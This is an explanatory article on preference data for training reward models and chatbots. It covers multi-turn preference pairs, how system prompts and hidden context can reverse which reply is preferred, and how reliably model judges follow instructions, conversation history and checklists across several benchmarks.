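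### When the same model writes the data and judges the result

Gemini 1.5 Pro generated both sides of the added pairs, simulated the user in the test and judged the outcome. If its standard for a good conversation is unusual, the reward model could have learned that standard and then been rated highly for matching it. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators and judge may be biased and recommend tests with human labels.

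A simple preference for Gemini's writing style can't explain the result, because Gemini also wrote the rejected replies. The main difference between the preferred and rejected replies was whether the assistant answered the user's question, which most people would also care about. RewardBench is a further check because its labels don't depend on Gemini's verdicts, but it mostly tests single replies.

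It is less certain that Gemini can judge whole conversations the way people do. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of conversations containing text and images, both turn by turn and as a whole. Several leading models agreed with the human raters about 60% of the time on single turns, and markedly less often on whole conversations. Text-only conversations may be easier to judge, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about any experiment in which a model compares long conversations, including Education Dialogue.

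The experiment also lacked a control to show why the added pairs helped, such as 31,000 more pairs written by Gemini that differed only in the last reply. If those had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from more data, or from data written by Gemini, rather than from spreading the differences over several turns.

These pairs also provide little practice with replies like the clarifying question, which looks worse at first but turns out better. The rejected assistant answers the wrong question at every turn, so each of its replies is already worse when the user receives it, and turn labels and conversation labels would nearly always agree.

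### A longer history or a different comparison?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a less promising result from multi-turn data in *AIR*, their study of which features of a preference dataset matter most. In one experiment, they separated prompts with earlier turns from those without, built preference pairs from each group in the same way, and trained a chatbot directly on the pairs.

The pairs with earlier turns raised the chatbot's score by 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10. They did not improve its scores on single-turn tests. The researchers call the gain marginal, but if it is measured on the 10-point scale, it isn't very small. In another of their experiments, preference training as a whole raised the same starting model's overall MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 7.20. They also note that current tests put little emphasis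 on multi-turn conversation, so an improvement in it could easily go unnoticed.

*AIR* and *MUSIC* seem to disagree about the value of multi-turn data, but they changed different things.

| | AIR | MUSIC |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Whether the shared history had earlier turns | Whether the two sides differed in several turns |
| What the data trained | A chatbot | A reward model |
| Multi-turn result | 0.7 higher on MT-Bench's second turn | Gemini preferred the resulting three-turn conversations |
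| Single-turn result | No gain | 1.5 percentage points higher on RewardBench |

Every pair in the *AIR* experiment differed only in the last reply. Training on such pairs with longer histories can teach a chatbot to use what the user said earlier, such as that they don't eat dairy, but it can't teach the chatbot that asking about dairy at the start would have avoided two unusable recipes, because both conversations in a pair start the same way. So even if a developer finds that longer histories help only a little, pairs that differ in several turns could still help.

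When Chen and colleagues trained judge models on their human ratings, turn-level preferences worked better than conversation-level ones, possibly because each turn label gives more information about what the rater liked. But models trained on conversation-level labels predicted turn-level preferences better than models trained on turn-level labels predicted conversation-level ones, so the conversation-level labels also contained useful information.

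Collecting both kinds of label need not double the raters' work, since a rater who has judged every turn has already read the conversation. But most chat interfaces continue only from the winning reply, so in the cooking example the clarifying question would lose at the first turn and the better conversation would never take place. Developers could continue both replies for a random sample of early turns and have a rater compare the finished conversations. How often the first and final choices differ would show how much their last-turn labels miss.

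## How can a system prompt reverse a preference?

In the cooking assistant example, the system prompt "Answer in one sentence" switched the preference from the chickpea curry reply to the fried rice reply, although neither reply changed. A system prompt can do this because it shows the rater what the developer wants and who the users are, which the rater would otherwise have to guess.

Suppose someone asks a cooking app how to make hollandaise sauce. Reply A explains every step, including how to rescue the sauce if it curdles. Reply B gives a temperature and the ratio of egg yolk to butter. A novice needs Reply A, but a professional chef would find it tedious. A rater who doesn't know who uses the app has to guess the mix of novices and chefs, and another rater may guess differently.

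In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic, and suggest this is one reason human raters sometimes agree on only about 65% of pairs.

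### Where the error comes from

Pitis and colleagues also derived a limit on how wrong an estimated preference can be when the context is uncertain. They stated it for reward models, but it applies equally to human raters.

Let Δ*z* be A's lead over B in context *z*, meaning A's value minus B's, and let *pz* be the true probability of that context given the user's message. Hats mark the rater's estimates. The true average lead and the estimated one are

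$$\Delta=\sum_z p_z\Delta_z,\qquad \hat\Delta=\sum_z \hat p_z\hat\Delta_z$$

The error is the difference between them:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p_z\Delta_z-\sum_z \hat p_z\hat\Delta_z$$

Next, add and subtract the same quantity, the rater's estimated leads weighted by the true probabilities. This changes nothing, but it lets the terms regroup:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p_z(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z)+\sum_z \hat\Delta_z(p_z-\hat p_z)$$

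The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\sum_z p_z|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z|+\sum_z|\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z-\hat p_z|$$

The first term on the right is the error within each context, weighted by how common the context is. The second is the error in guessing the context. This second term grows with the difference the rater sees between the replies, and is zero when the rater thinks they are equally good.

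Here are some invented numbers for the hollandaise question.

| User | True probability | A's lead | Rater's guess at the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Expert | 0.3 | −3 | 0.6 |

On average, A is better by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The rater knows exactly how useful each reply is to each kind of user but assumes that 60% of users are experts when only 30% are, and so estimates A's average advantage as 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0. With the logistic function from earlier, A should win about 62% of the time, but this rater would choose it only 27% of the time. The whole error of 1.5 comes from the second term (2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3).

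The bound is only an upper limit, because two mistakes can cancel out. If the same rater also thought that A led by 5 among novices, the estimate would be 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. The bound allows an error of up to 4.5, but this estimate is only 0.3 below the true 0.5, and the rater would still pick the right reply despite both mistakes.

If the system prompt includes the line "Our users are professional chefs," the probability that the user is an expert becomes 1, and B wins by 3. A rater who never saw the prompt and pictured a novice would be off by 5. The earlier average was right for a mixed audience, but the system prompt narrows the question to which reply is better for professional chefs.

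More detailed context isn't always better, though. If the context were "the preferred reply is B", judging would be trivial, but guessing that context would be as hard as judging the replies without it. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between the two kinds of error is smooth. They also suggest that developers could gain more by paying people to write down the context than by paying them to rank replies to ambiguous messages, since there are probably fewer contexts than possible replies. That seems plausible, but they did not test it with human annotators.

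### What pooled labels measure instead

The derivation assumes expected utility, meaning that the right verdict for a mixed audience is found by averaging how much better one reply is than the other across users. Ordinary preference labels record which reply won, and training commonly discards any record of how much better it was.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a system prompt that the raters saw but the dataset left out. They prove that when context is hidden, a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited labels, with all pairs compared equally often, ranks replies by their *Borda count*. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a reply beats another reply from the same set.

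If novices instead prefer A by only 1 and experts prefer B by 4, B is better by 0.5 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). But if each rater has one user in mind and picks the better reply for that user, A still gets 70% of the labels. If raters instead choose probabilistically, following the logistic function within each context, A gets about 52%. Either way, the reward model learns to prefer A, even though it is worse on average.

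Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training the chatbot on preference labels pooled from all users would make it mention the grants less, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

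Expected utility isn't always the better rule, and the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rules also rank replies the same way when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. But the researchers proved that no method can always recover expected utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

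The researchers demonstrated the effect with the HH-RLHF dataset. Its raters followed instructions to judge helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. The third model's training data didn't show which instructions applied to each label. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

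| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful reply above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the labels gave a compromise that neither group of raters had expressed. The missing context was the judge instructions, but a missing system prompt should cause a similar problem. As a partial remedy, the researchers had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply and used the low end. The best version cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing what the missing context was.

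### Pairs built to flip

Pitis and colleagues tested whether models use the context they are given by building datasets in which only the context determines which reply is better. Each item has one user message, two replies and two contexts, and the reply that is better under one context is worse under the other. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the food industry.

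The researchers wrote two kinds of context. "Criteria" are short sentences stating what matters, such as whether the essay considers the economic impact. "Scenarios" describe the person's situation and leave the rater to work out what matters. In the pizza example, one student is writing for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition.

A model that ignores the context must give the same answer to both halves of an item, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. Most tests lack this useful property. On Preference Bench, an earlier dataset that also supplies criteria, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the criteria and 86.0% with them, so a high score there is almost no evidence that the judge used them.

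The table shows accuracy with context in 2024. Without context, every model scored between 49% and 52% on the first two tests. The last column is for Multifaceted Bench, where the context is a system prompt.

| Rater | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
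| The same model, fine-tuned on reversal pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Human raters, 100 pairs per test | 97% | 95% | not tested |

Models were much better at applying a stated criterion than at working out what a situation called for. People did both with almost no trouble, so unclear scenarios alone don't explain the gap. The fine-tuned model's scores of 98% and 96% are less impressive than they look, because it had trained on about 10,000 items of the same kind, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers designed the items to be easy to judge once the context was known.

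Developers usually write one system prompt for thousands of conversations, rather than a new criterion for each message. To imitate this, the researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test set according to each one. The fine-tuned model matched these labels 80.3% of the time on average when given the profile, compared with 52.8% without it. For two of the profiles, its accuracy without context was only 31% and 37%, well below chance, apparently because these users wanted the opposite of what the model favored by default.

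Later projects have extended the approach. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model trained on lists of replies ranked by a written principle, so that a developer can supply a new principle without retraining the model. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four replies in different styles. For each reply, a language model then writes a user message that makes that reply the best of the four, without naming the desired style. A reward model that always picked the same reply would be right for one message in four.

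### When the context is a system prompt

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced Multifaceted Bench in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They wanted a chatbot that could adapt to different people through its system prompt, without retraining for each person. They suspected that most open models had never learned to follow more specific system prompts because their training included only generic ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant."

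The training data uses about 66,000 user messages from existing preference datasets. For each message, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of values covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, turned each set into a system prompt, and wrote a reply to suit it. In one example, the user asks for a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The system prompt describes a mentor who presents several ways to tackle a problem to an audience that knows the basics, so the reply gives two versions of the function. Someone who wanted only working code would prefer a shorter answer.

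To make a preference pair, Lee and colleagues picked one of the three system prompts. They labeled the reply written for that prompt as chosen and a reply written for one of the other two as rejected. The rejected reply is therefore a good answer, but to a different system prompt.

The benchmark uses the same structure on a smaller scale, with three system prompts for each of 315 messages. Human annotators checked the items and removed 2.5%, which left 921. Pitis and colleagues paired replies that shared a user message to get 918 comparisons.

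GPT-4 Turbo scored 64% on these comparisons, well below its 90% on stated criteria, but some of the gap may come from the labels. The replies weren't written to contrast with each other. If one system prompt asks for a formal tone and the other for practical examples, a formal reply with practical examples suits both, and the label is close to arbitrary. Nobody measured how often people agree with these labels, so it's hard to say how far the best score, 78.7%, is from the highest achievable score. Fine-tuning did raise the Mistral model's score by 11 points on data it had not trained on, which suggests that the models' weakness accounts for much of the low scores.

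Part of the problem may be how reward models process their input. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, note that most of them receive the system prompt, the user's message and the reply as one continuous text, with the system prompt as just the opening passage. Their own scorer keeps the system prompt separate and refers back to it for each new word. They trained it on Lee and colleagues' pairs and used it to steer small chatbots as they generated replies. With the smallest chatbot, the average rating on Multifaceted Bench rose from 3.25 to 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the strongest competing method. But the ratings came from GPT-4o mini, and because they measure finished replies, they don't show how accurately the scorer would choose between two given replies.

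### Instructions that judges ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tested two instructions that should have overturned a judge's normal standards, adding one or the other to ordinary preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and Preference Bench. The inverted instruction called for bad examples and higher ratings for poor replies, so a judge that obeyed would disagree with the original labels most of the time. The nonsense instruction called for nonsensical replies and random ratings, so agreement should have fallen to 50%.

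| Judge | Inverted: Arena | Inverted: Preference Bench | Nonsense: Arena | Nonsense: Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 71.9% | 46.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.8% | 86.5% | 54.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 51.8% | 29.3% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 35.2% | 30.8% | 45.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.3% | 30.9% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

Telling Llama 3 8B Instruct to reverse its standards only lowered its agreement with the Preference Bench labels from 88.3% with no instruction to 86.5%. Even GPT-4 Turbo, which handled the nonsense instruction almost perfectly, sided with the original label in 39% of Arena pairs when it should have chosen the worse reply.

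The nonsense results are harder to interpret because the instruction contains two different demands. A judge that followed "the reply should be nonsensical" would favor the worse reply and score below 50%. Llama 3 70B Instruct may have done this on Preference Bench.

These tests are also more extreme than any real system prompt, since no developer asks for bad answers, and a judge might be trained to resist such a request. The tests are still informative because a judge that doesn't account for an instruction this blunt can't be relied on to account for one like "Answer in one sentence".

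Newer tests suggest the problem persists. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. The judge tested did so for 16.8% of replies from one chatbot, Gemma, and 32.2% of those from another, Llama. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand against the originals. Badly reversed criteria could still explain some of the unchanged verdicts, but they are unlikely to explain most of them.

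*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested a subtler change, keeping the description of each quality level but reversing the numbers, so that the best level got the lowest score. This affected every judge to some degree, even after allowing for the ordinary variation between two runs of the same judge.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of reversal. Its system-level text lists things the assistant remembers about the user, and the conversation describes a situation. In one example, the assistant remembers that the user insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand, and the user wants help ordering at a counter in a market. The user's wristband has enough credit for that coffee in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. The request and the four candidate replies stay the same, but the best reply changes.

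Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, chose suitable replies in both situations for 23.6% to 66.4% of the 1,227 pairs. Random choice would succeed 12.5% of the time, and a model that ignored the situation would never succeed. (This is a stricter measure than accuracy on single items. GPT-4 Turbo's 75% on scenarios would mean getting both halves right somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time, so these figures don't show that models have become worse.)

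The errors went in both directions. Claude Opus 5 applied the remembered preference in 11.5% of the situations where the preference didn't fit. At least a third of its pairs failed, so in many other pairs it must have made an error where the preference did fit. An explicit warning that a true preference may not apply cut the 11.5% error rate to 3.6%.

When Lu and colleagues removed the candidates and had the models write their own answers, success fell to between 3.6% and 18.3%. Claude Opus 5 had picked the right coffee in both situations, but when writing freely it told the user with too little credit to skip the urn and find another shop. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for choosing between candidates, because a model judge graded the written answers under different rules. Still, recognizing the better reply was apparently easier than writing it, which is encouraging for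 using these models as judges.

Even when a judge follows a system prompt faithfully, the prompt may not settle which reply is better. "Be thorough but concise," for example, doesn't specify how much thoroughness to give up for brevity. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined grading criteria with such gaps. Judges without step-by-step reasoning made up their own rules, such as picking whichever reply won on more criteria. A leading reasoning model still didn't state the trade-off its verdict depended on. Its verdict may well match a human rater's, but not because of the instructions.

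### What people do with added context

All the reversal datasets so far use contexts written by language models, and most of their labels come from language models too. The best human evidence comes from *Contextualized Evaluations*, which gave some raters a list of clarifying questions and answers for each vague query. For someone making a first pumpkin pie, the list might show that the pie must be dairy-free, serve twelve and take under an hour.

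The experiment had three conditions. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the raters saw the list. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, both did. Only the change from the first condition to the second shows whether context reverses a preference between the *same* two replies. The table gives the share of comparisons each chatbot won, and the rest were ties.

| Chatbots compared | Raters | No context | Raters only | Raters and chatbots |
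|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs. Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs. Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs. Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Showing the context only to the raters never changed which chatbot people preferred overall. Among model judges, it reversed the order in two comparisons and broke a near tie in the third. People's preferences did change in two of the comparisons in the last column, but the chatbots had written new replies after seeing the context, so these changes don't count as reversals here.

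People's preferences may still have flipped often, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If the dairy-free requirement moved one vote from GPT-4o to Gemini and a request for detail moved another from Gemini to GPT-4o, the totals would stay the same. With about 100 questions per comparison and a different context for each, many reversals probably canceled out.

Agreement among human raters rose by 3 to 5 points when they saw the context, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The only significant gain for people, 8.7 points, came from one comparison in which the chatbots had the context too. Model judges gained 8 to 11 points from seeing the context, and all of these gains were significant. The researchers think models check a list of requirements more systematically than people do.

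Before choosing, the human raters who saw the list also had to mark whether each reply satisfied each answer on it. That step alone could make raters more consistent, so a developer who only displayed a system prompt above the conversation might see a smaller effect. Raters' attention did seem to shift, since explanations based on style, tone or length became 5 to 7 points less common across people and models, at least as GPT-4o classified them.

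For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's annotators wrote a variety of system prompts themselves. They then chatted with the models and judged how consistently the replies followed the instructions over the whole conversation. Meta used this preference data to train both the reward model and the chatbot.

The published example is another cooking assistant. It plans two or three days of meals at a time for a busy family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers, and should assume three days if the user doesn't say how many. Each day needs breakfast, lunch, a snack and dinner. The assistant has to ask whether the user approves the plan, and only then write a grocery list.

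Suppose the user says, "Plan some dinners for us." One reply lists five dinners and everything to buy for them. The other gives a three-day plan with all the meals and asks whether it looks right. A rater without the system prompt would have good reason to choose the first, which does what the user asked and saves a step. Under the system prompt it has the wrong number of days, leaves out most of the meals and writes the grocery list too soon. (Whether "dinners" should override the instruction to plan every meal is a question of priority between user and developer, which has its own rules.)

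Annotators who write the prompts themselves are sure to know the instructions, but they may also judge replies by things they meant and didn't write. An annotator who pictured a family that hates fish could mark down a salmon recipe even if the prompt never mentioned fish. A second rater who saw only the text could catch such cases. Meta doesn't report agreement for these labels, or how many there are, because it counts them under general English.

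### Prompts that the rater never sees

When building preference data, researchers use some system prompts only to produce replies with a known strength or weakness. They then remove these prompts, which were never meant to guide a rater.

For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected some ordinary replies and others from models with an added system prompt that told them to make subtle factual errors. They then dropped the sets where two language models disagreed on accuracy, which were about 30% of the total. They also used system prompts to get harmful replies from models that would normally refuse.

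Deliberate errors were easier for reward models to detect than errors that chatbots had made on their own. A test with only deliberate errors would therefore overestimate how well a reward model catches natural ones. Malik and colleagues used both kinds because there weren't enough natural errors to fill the test.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a reply stays on topic. The researchers describe rewriting the user's message slightly and collecting answers to the altered version, although their summary table lists the method as a variation of the system prompt. In either case, the rater sees only the original message. The researchers checked the method but not every example, so the labels depend on the assumption that an answer to the altered question is a worse answer to the original. It usually will be, but if the alteration was tiny, the reply labeled worse may still answer the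 original question well.

Hidden prompts can also improve replies. Meta used system prompts to get more readable code from Llama 3, with helpful comments and clearer variable names, and trained the chatbot on the results.

What a label means therefore depends on what happened to the system prompt.

| System prompt | Example | What "chosen" means |
|---|---|---|
| The rater sees it, and both replies were supposed to follow it | Meta's annotators in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | The better reply for this developer |
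| The rater sees it, but one reply was written for a different prompt | Lee and colleagues | The reply that suits this prompt, which may lose under the other |
| Researchers used it to create a flaw, then removed it | Malik and colleagues | The better reply to the user's message alone |
| It was active in a real product, but the rater couldn't see it | A user voting in a company's app | The reply that someone unaware of the developer's instructions liked more |

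The last case is the most troublesome because, unlike in the first three, nobody decided what the label should depend on. Users who vote in an app can't see the system prompt, so they may vote against a reply for following it. Their votes are poor evidence of which reply followed the system prompt better, but they are still good evidence of what users like. A developer might want to know, for example, that people dislike one-sentence answers.

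Anyone reusing a dataset therefore needs to know why a system prompt was included before deciding whether to keep it. Removing the meal planner's instructions would make its labels misleading, as it did with the cooking assistant's. But keeping a prompt that asked for subtle factual errors also causes harm, because the accurate reply is still marked as chosen even though it doesn't follow the prompt. A reward model trained on enough such pairs could learn to prefer replies that ignore the system prompt.

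## How reliable are model judges when there is history or a system prompt?

Even when a dataset preserves the whole conversation and the right system prompt, a model judge still has to find the parts that matter. In 2023, the layout of the judge's input could be enough to make it fail at this. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to the two-turn questions in MT-Bench. One of the second questions reads "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." A rater can't judge an answer to that without knowing the previous response.

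The researchers first put the two turns into separate prompts. GPT-4 then had trouble locating the chatbot's earlier reply, and in one published case it referred to the wrong text and reached a wrong verdict. They switched to showing both full conversations in a single prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, and the problem became much less common. (Layout can also sway a judge by presenting one answer as a user's objection, as in the rebuttal experiments described earlier.)

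When shown both conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human raters as often on the second turn as on the first. There were 58 raters, mostly graduate students.

| Raters compared | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, ties included | 66% | 66% |
| Two people, ties included | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and a person, ties excluded | 85% | 85% |
| Two people, ties excluded | 81% | 82% |

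Random raters would agree 33% of the time with ties included and 50% with ties excluded. The 85% figures are well above chance, but they leave out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. The six chatbots also differed greatly in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of votes between closely matched chatbots and on nearly all votes between the most unequal ones.

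When people who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its judgment, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Many of the disagreements may have been close calls, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone who was right the first time.

A single earlier turn is a very short history, and MT-Bench has no developer instructions to follow. More recent tests cover both.

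### Ranking replies by the instructions they follow

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell which replies follow instructions better. It contains 842 instructions and 6,011 replies from 16 chatbots. Some instructions are a single message, while others depend on requirements from earlier turns or a system prompt. Each instruction has a checklist of requirements, about five on average, and human annotators or short programs recorded which requirements each reply met.

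One reply ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. Suppose the checklist for the cooking assistant contains "one sentence" and "vegetarian dishes only". The fried rice reply is one sentence long but includes bacon, while the chickpea curry reply is vegetarian but three sentences long. Neither ranks above the other, so the benchmark would have no label for this pair. "Make a chickpea and spinach curry" meets both requirements and would rank above both replies. A judge's wrong ranking therefore can't be explained by an arguable trade-off between requirements.

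Two annotators then reviewed each ranked pair, and Wen and colleagues kept only the 71.2% that both confirmed. All the replies to a given instruction came from the same chatbot, which limits differences in style. The better reply was the longer one in 49% of pairs, so favoring longer replies would not help a judge either.

In the main test, judges ranked the replies without seeing the checklist. General-purpose models compared replies two at a time, and reward models scored each reply. The table shows Kendall's tau-b between each judge's ranking and the human-checked ranking.

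| Judge | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B RM-RB2 (reward model) | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 |

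If a judge never declares a tie, a tau-b of 0.589 means it orders about 79% of the pairs correctly, and 0.460 means about 73%. Even Gemini-3-Flash, the best judge in this test, therefore got roughly one multi-turn pair in four wrong.

The stronger general-purpose judges all scored lower on multi-turn items than on single-turn ones, while the two reward models in the table scored higher. Of the 17 judges tested this way, five scored higher on multi-turn items, and three of those were reward models. The better of the two reward models in the table still scored only 0.208 on multi-turn items, which corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly. Scores dropped more consistently on items with system prompts, where 16 of the 17 judges did worse than on single-turn items.

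These gaps don't isolate the effect of context, because the three groups contain different instructions from different sources. The single-turn group has 393 instructions averaging 5.5 requirements each, the multi-turn group has 202 averaging 4.5, and the system prompt group has 247 averaging 5.9. A controlled test would take one set of replies and one requirement, such as "no meat", and move the requirement from the latest message to an earlier turn or to the system prompt.

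In about a fifth of the items in the system prompt group, the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, and most judges tended to favor the wrong side. If the published averages count every instruction equally, scores on the remaining items would be about 0.57 for Gemini-3-Flash, 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.38 for GLM-4.6, all close to the same judges' single-turn scores. GPT-5-mini would score 0.46, still somewhat below its single-turn score. For several judges, then, most of the apparent difficulty with system prompts may come from deciding whose instruction takes priority.

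Wen and colleagues also found that judges did worse on conversations of four or more turns, on instructions with many requirements and on replies from stronger chatbots. Their weakness on stronger chatbots is a problem for anyone using an old judge to train a new chatbot, because mistakes become fewer and less obvious as replies improve.

### Giving the judge a checklist

In a second task, the judges received the checklist and marked each requirement as met or not met. A reply's score was the share of requirements it met, and the scores produced a ranking. People who hadn't helped build the dataset did this task too.

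| Rater, with a checklist | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.761 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.639 | 0.570 | 0.619 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.409 |

With the checklist, the gaps between the groups mostly closed. Gemini-3-Flash's score on multi-turn items rose from 0.460 to 0.599, and GLM-4.6's score on system-prompt items more than doubled. On single-turn items, GPT-5-mini's score changed little, and the scores of Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell slightly. The checklist therefore helped mainly where the requirements were spread over a conversation or a system prompt.

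The likely reason is that someone had already read the conversation and written down which requirements applied. If the cooking assistant's checklist says "no meat", the judge doesn't have to notice that the user mentioned being vegetarian two turns ago. A checklist can also resolve conflicts between instructions in advance. In one published example, the system prompt asks for three bullet points and the user asks for five, and the checklist includes only the system prompt's request.

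This makes a checklist useful, but the difficult part becomes writing it. Wen and colleagues used language models to draft their checklists or took existing ones from other benchmarks, then had people correct them all. A developer who skipped the correction might leave out the same requirement that a judge without a checklist would have overlooked.

People performed better than any model, averaging 0.755 against 0.609 for Gemini-3-Pro. People also scored lower on multi-turn items than on the others, another sign that these items may simply be harder. The main test has no human baseline, so these results don't show how well people would rank the replies without a checklist.

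Judges were much better at confirming that a reply met a requirement than at catching a violation. The benchmark scores each skill with F1, which for violations combines the share of reported violations that were real with the share of real violations that the judge reported.

| Rater | F1 for requirements met | F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
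| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.845 | 0.335 |

About three quarters of the requirements in the benchmark were met, so a judge that approved everything would be right about three quarters of the time and miss every violation. A preference label often depends on catching a violation, since the two replies may differ only in one broken instruction.

Judges' performance also depended on the type of requirement. They handled word counts and formats best. They struggled most with style and with "situation" requirements, such as staying in character, where they also fell furthest behind people. Developers may care most about these requirements, since system prompts often specify a persona or a tone.

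### When judges agree with one another

Checklists also make judges agree more, which can make their judgments seem more reliable than they are. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of 209 conversations with 12 to 76 turns, provides an example. In one conversation, the user mentions in the second turn that there is cat hair all over the couch. After about forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are deadly to cats.

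The benchmark mainly tests chatbots, but model judges do most of the grading. GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each judged one scoring item at a time, yes or no, such as whether a list of flowers avoids every species toxic to cats. Each judge received the item, a note on borderline cases, the reply and the conversation history. Across 77,481 items, the three had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.835, and any two of them gave the same answer 94.1% of the time.

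This agreement is very high for such long conversations. But the judge can already read in the scoring item that the cat matters. If the item's author had left a toxic plant off the list of forbidden species, all three judges might well pass a reply that recommended it, and kappa would stay just as high. Ye and colleagues report how well the judges agree with one another but give no figure for their agreement with people.

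The judges also differed in strictness. On average, Qwen 3.6 gave chatbots 63.8 points out of 100, while GPT-5.2 gave them 59.0. Their average scores for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 8.7 points. On items that tested whether a chatbot waited for certain conditions to be met before acting, Qwen 3.6 gave an average of 60.8 and GPT-5.2 gave 51.1, so at least one of them must have been too lenient or too strict there.

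The judges ranked the 22 chatbot configurations nearly identically (rank correlations of at least 0.98), so their difference in strictness hardly affects a leaderboard. It could affect preference labels if a developer scored one reply with Qwen 3.6 and the other with GPT-5.2, because a reply could win just by having the more lenient judge. Using the same judge for both replies avoids this.

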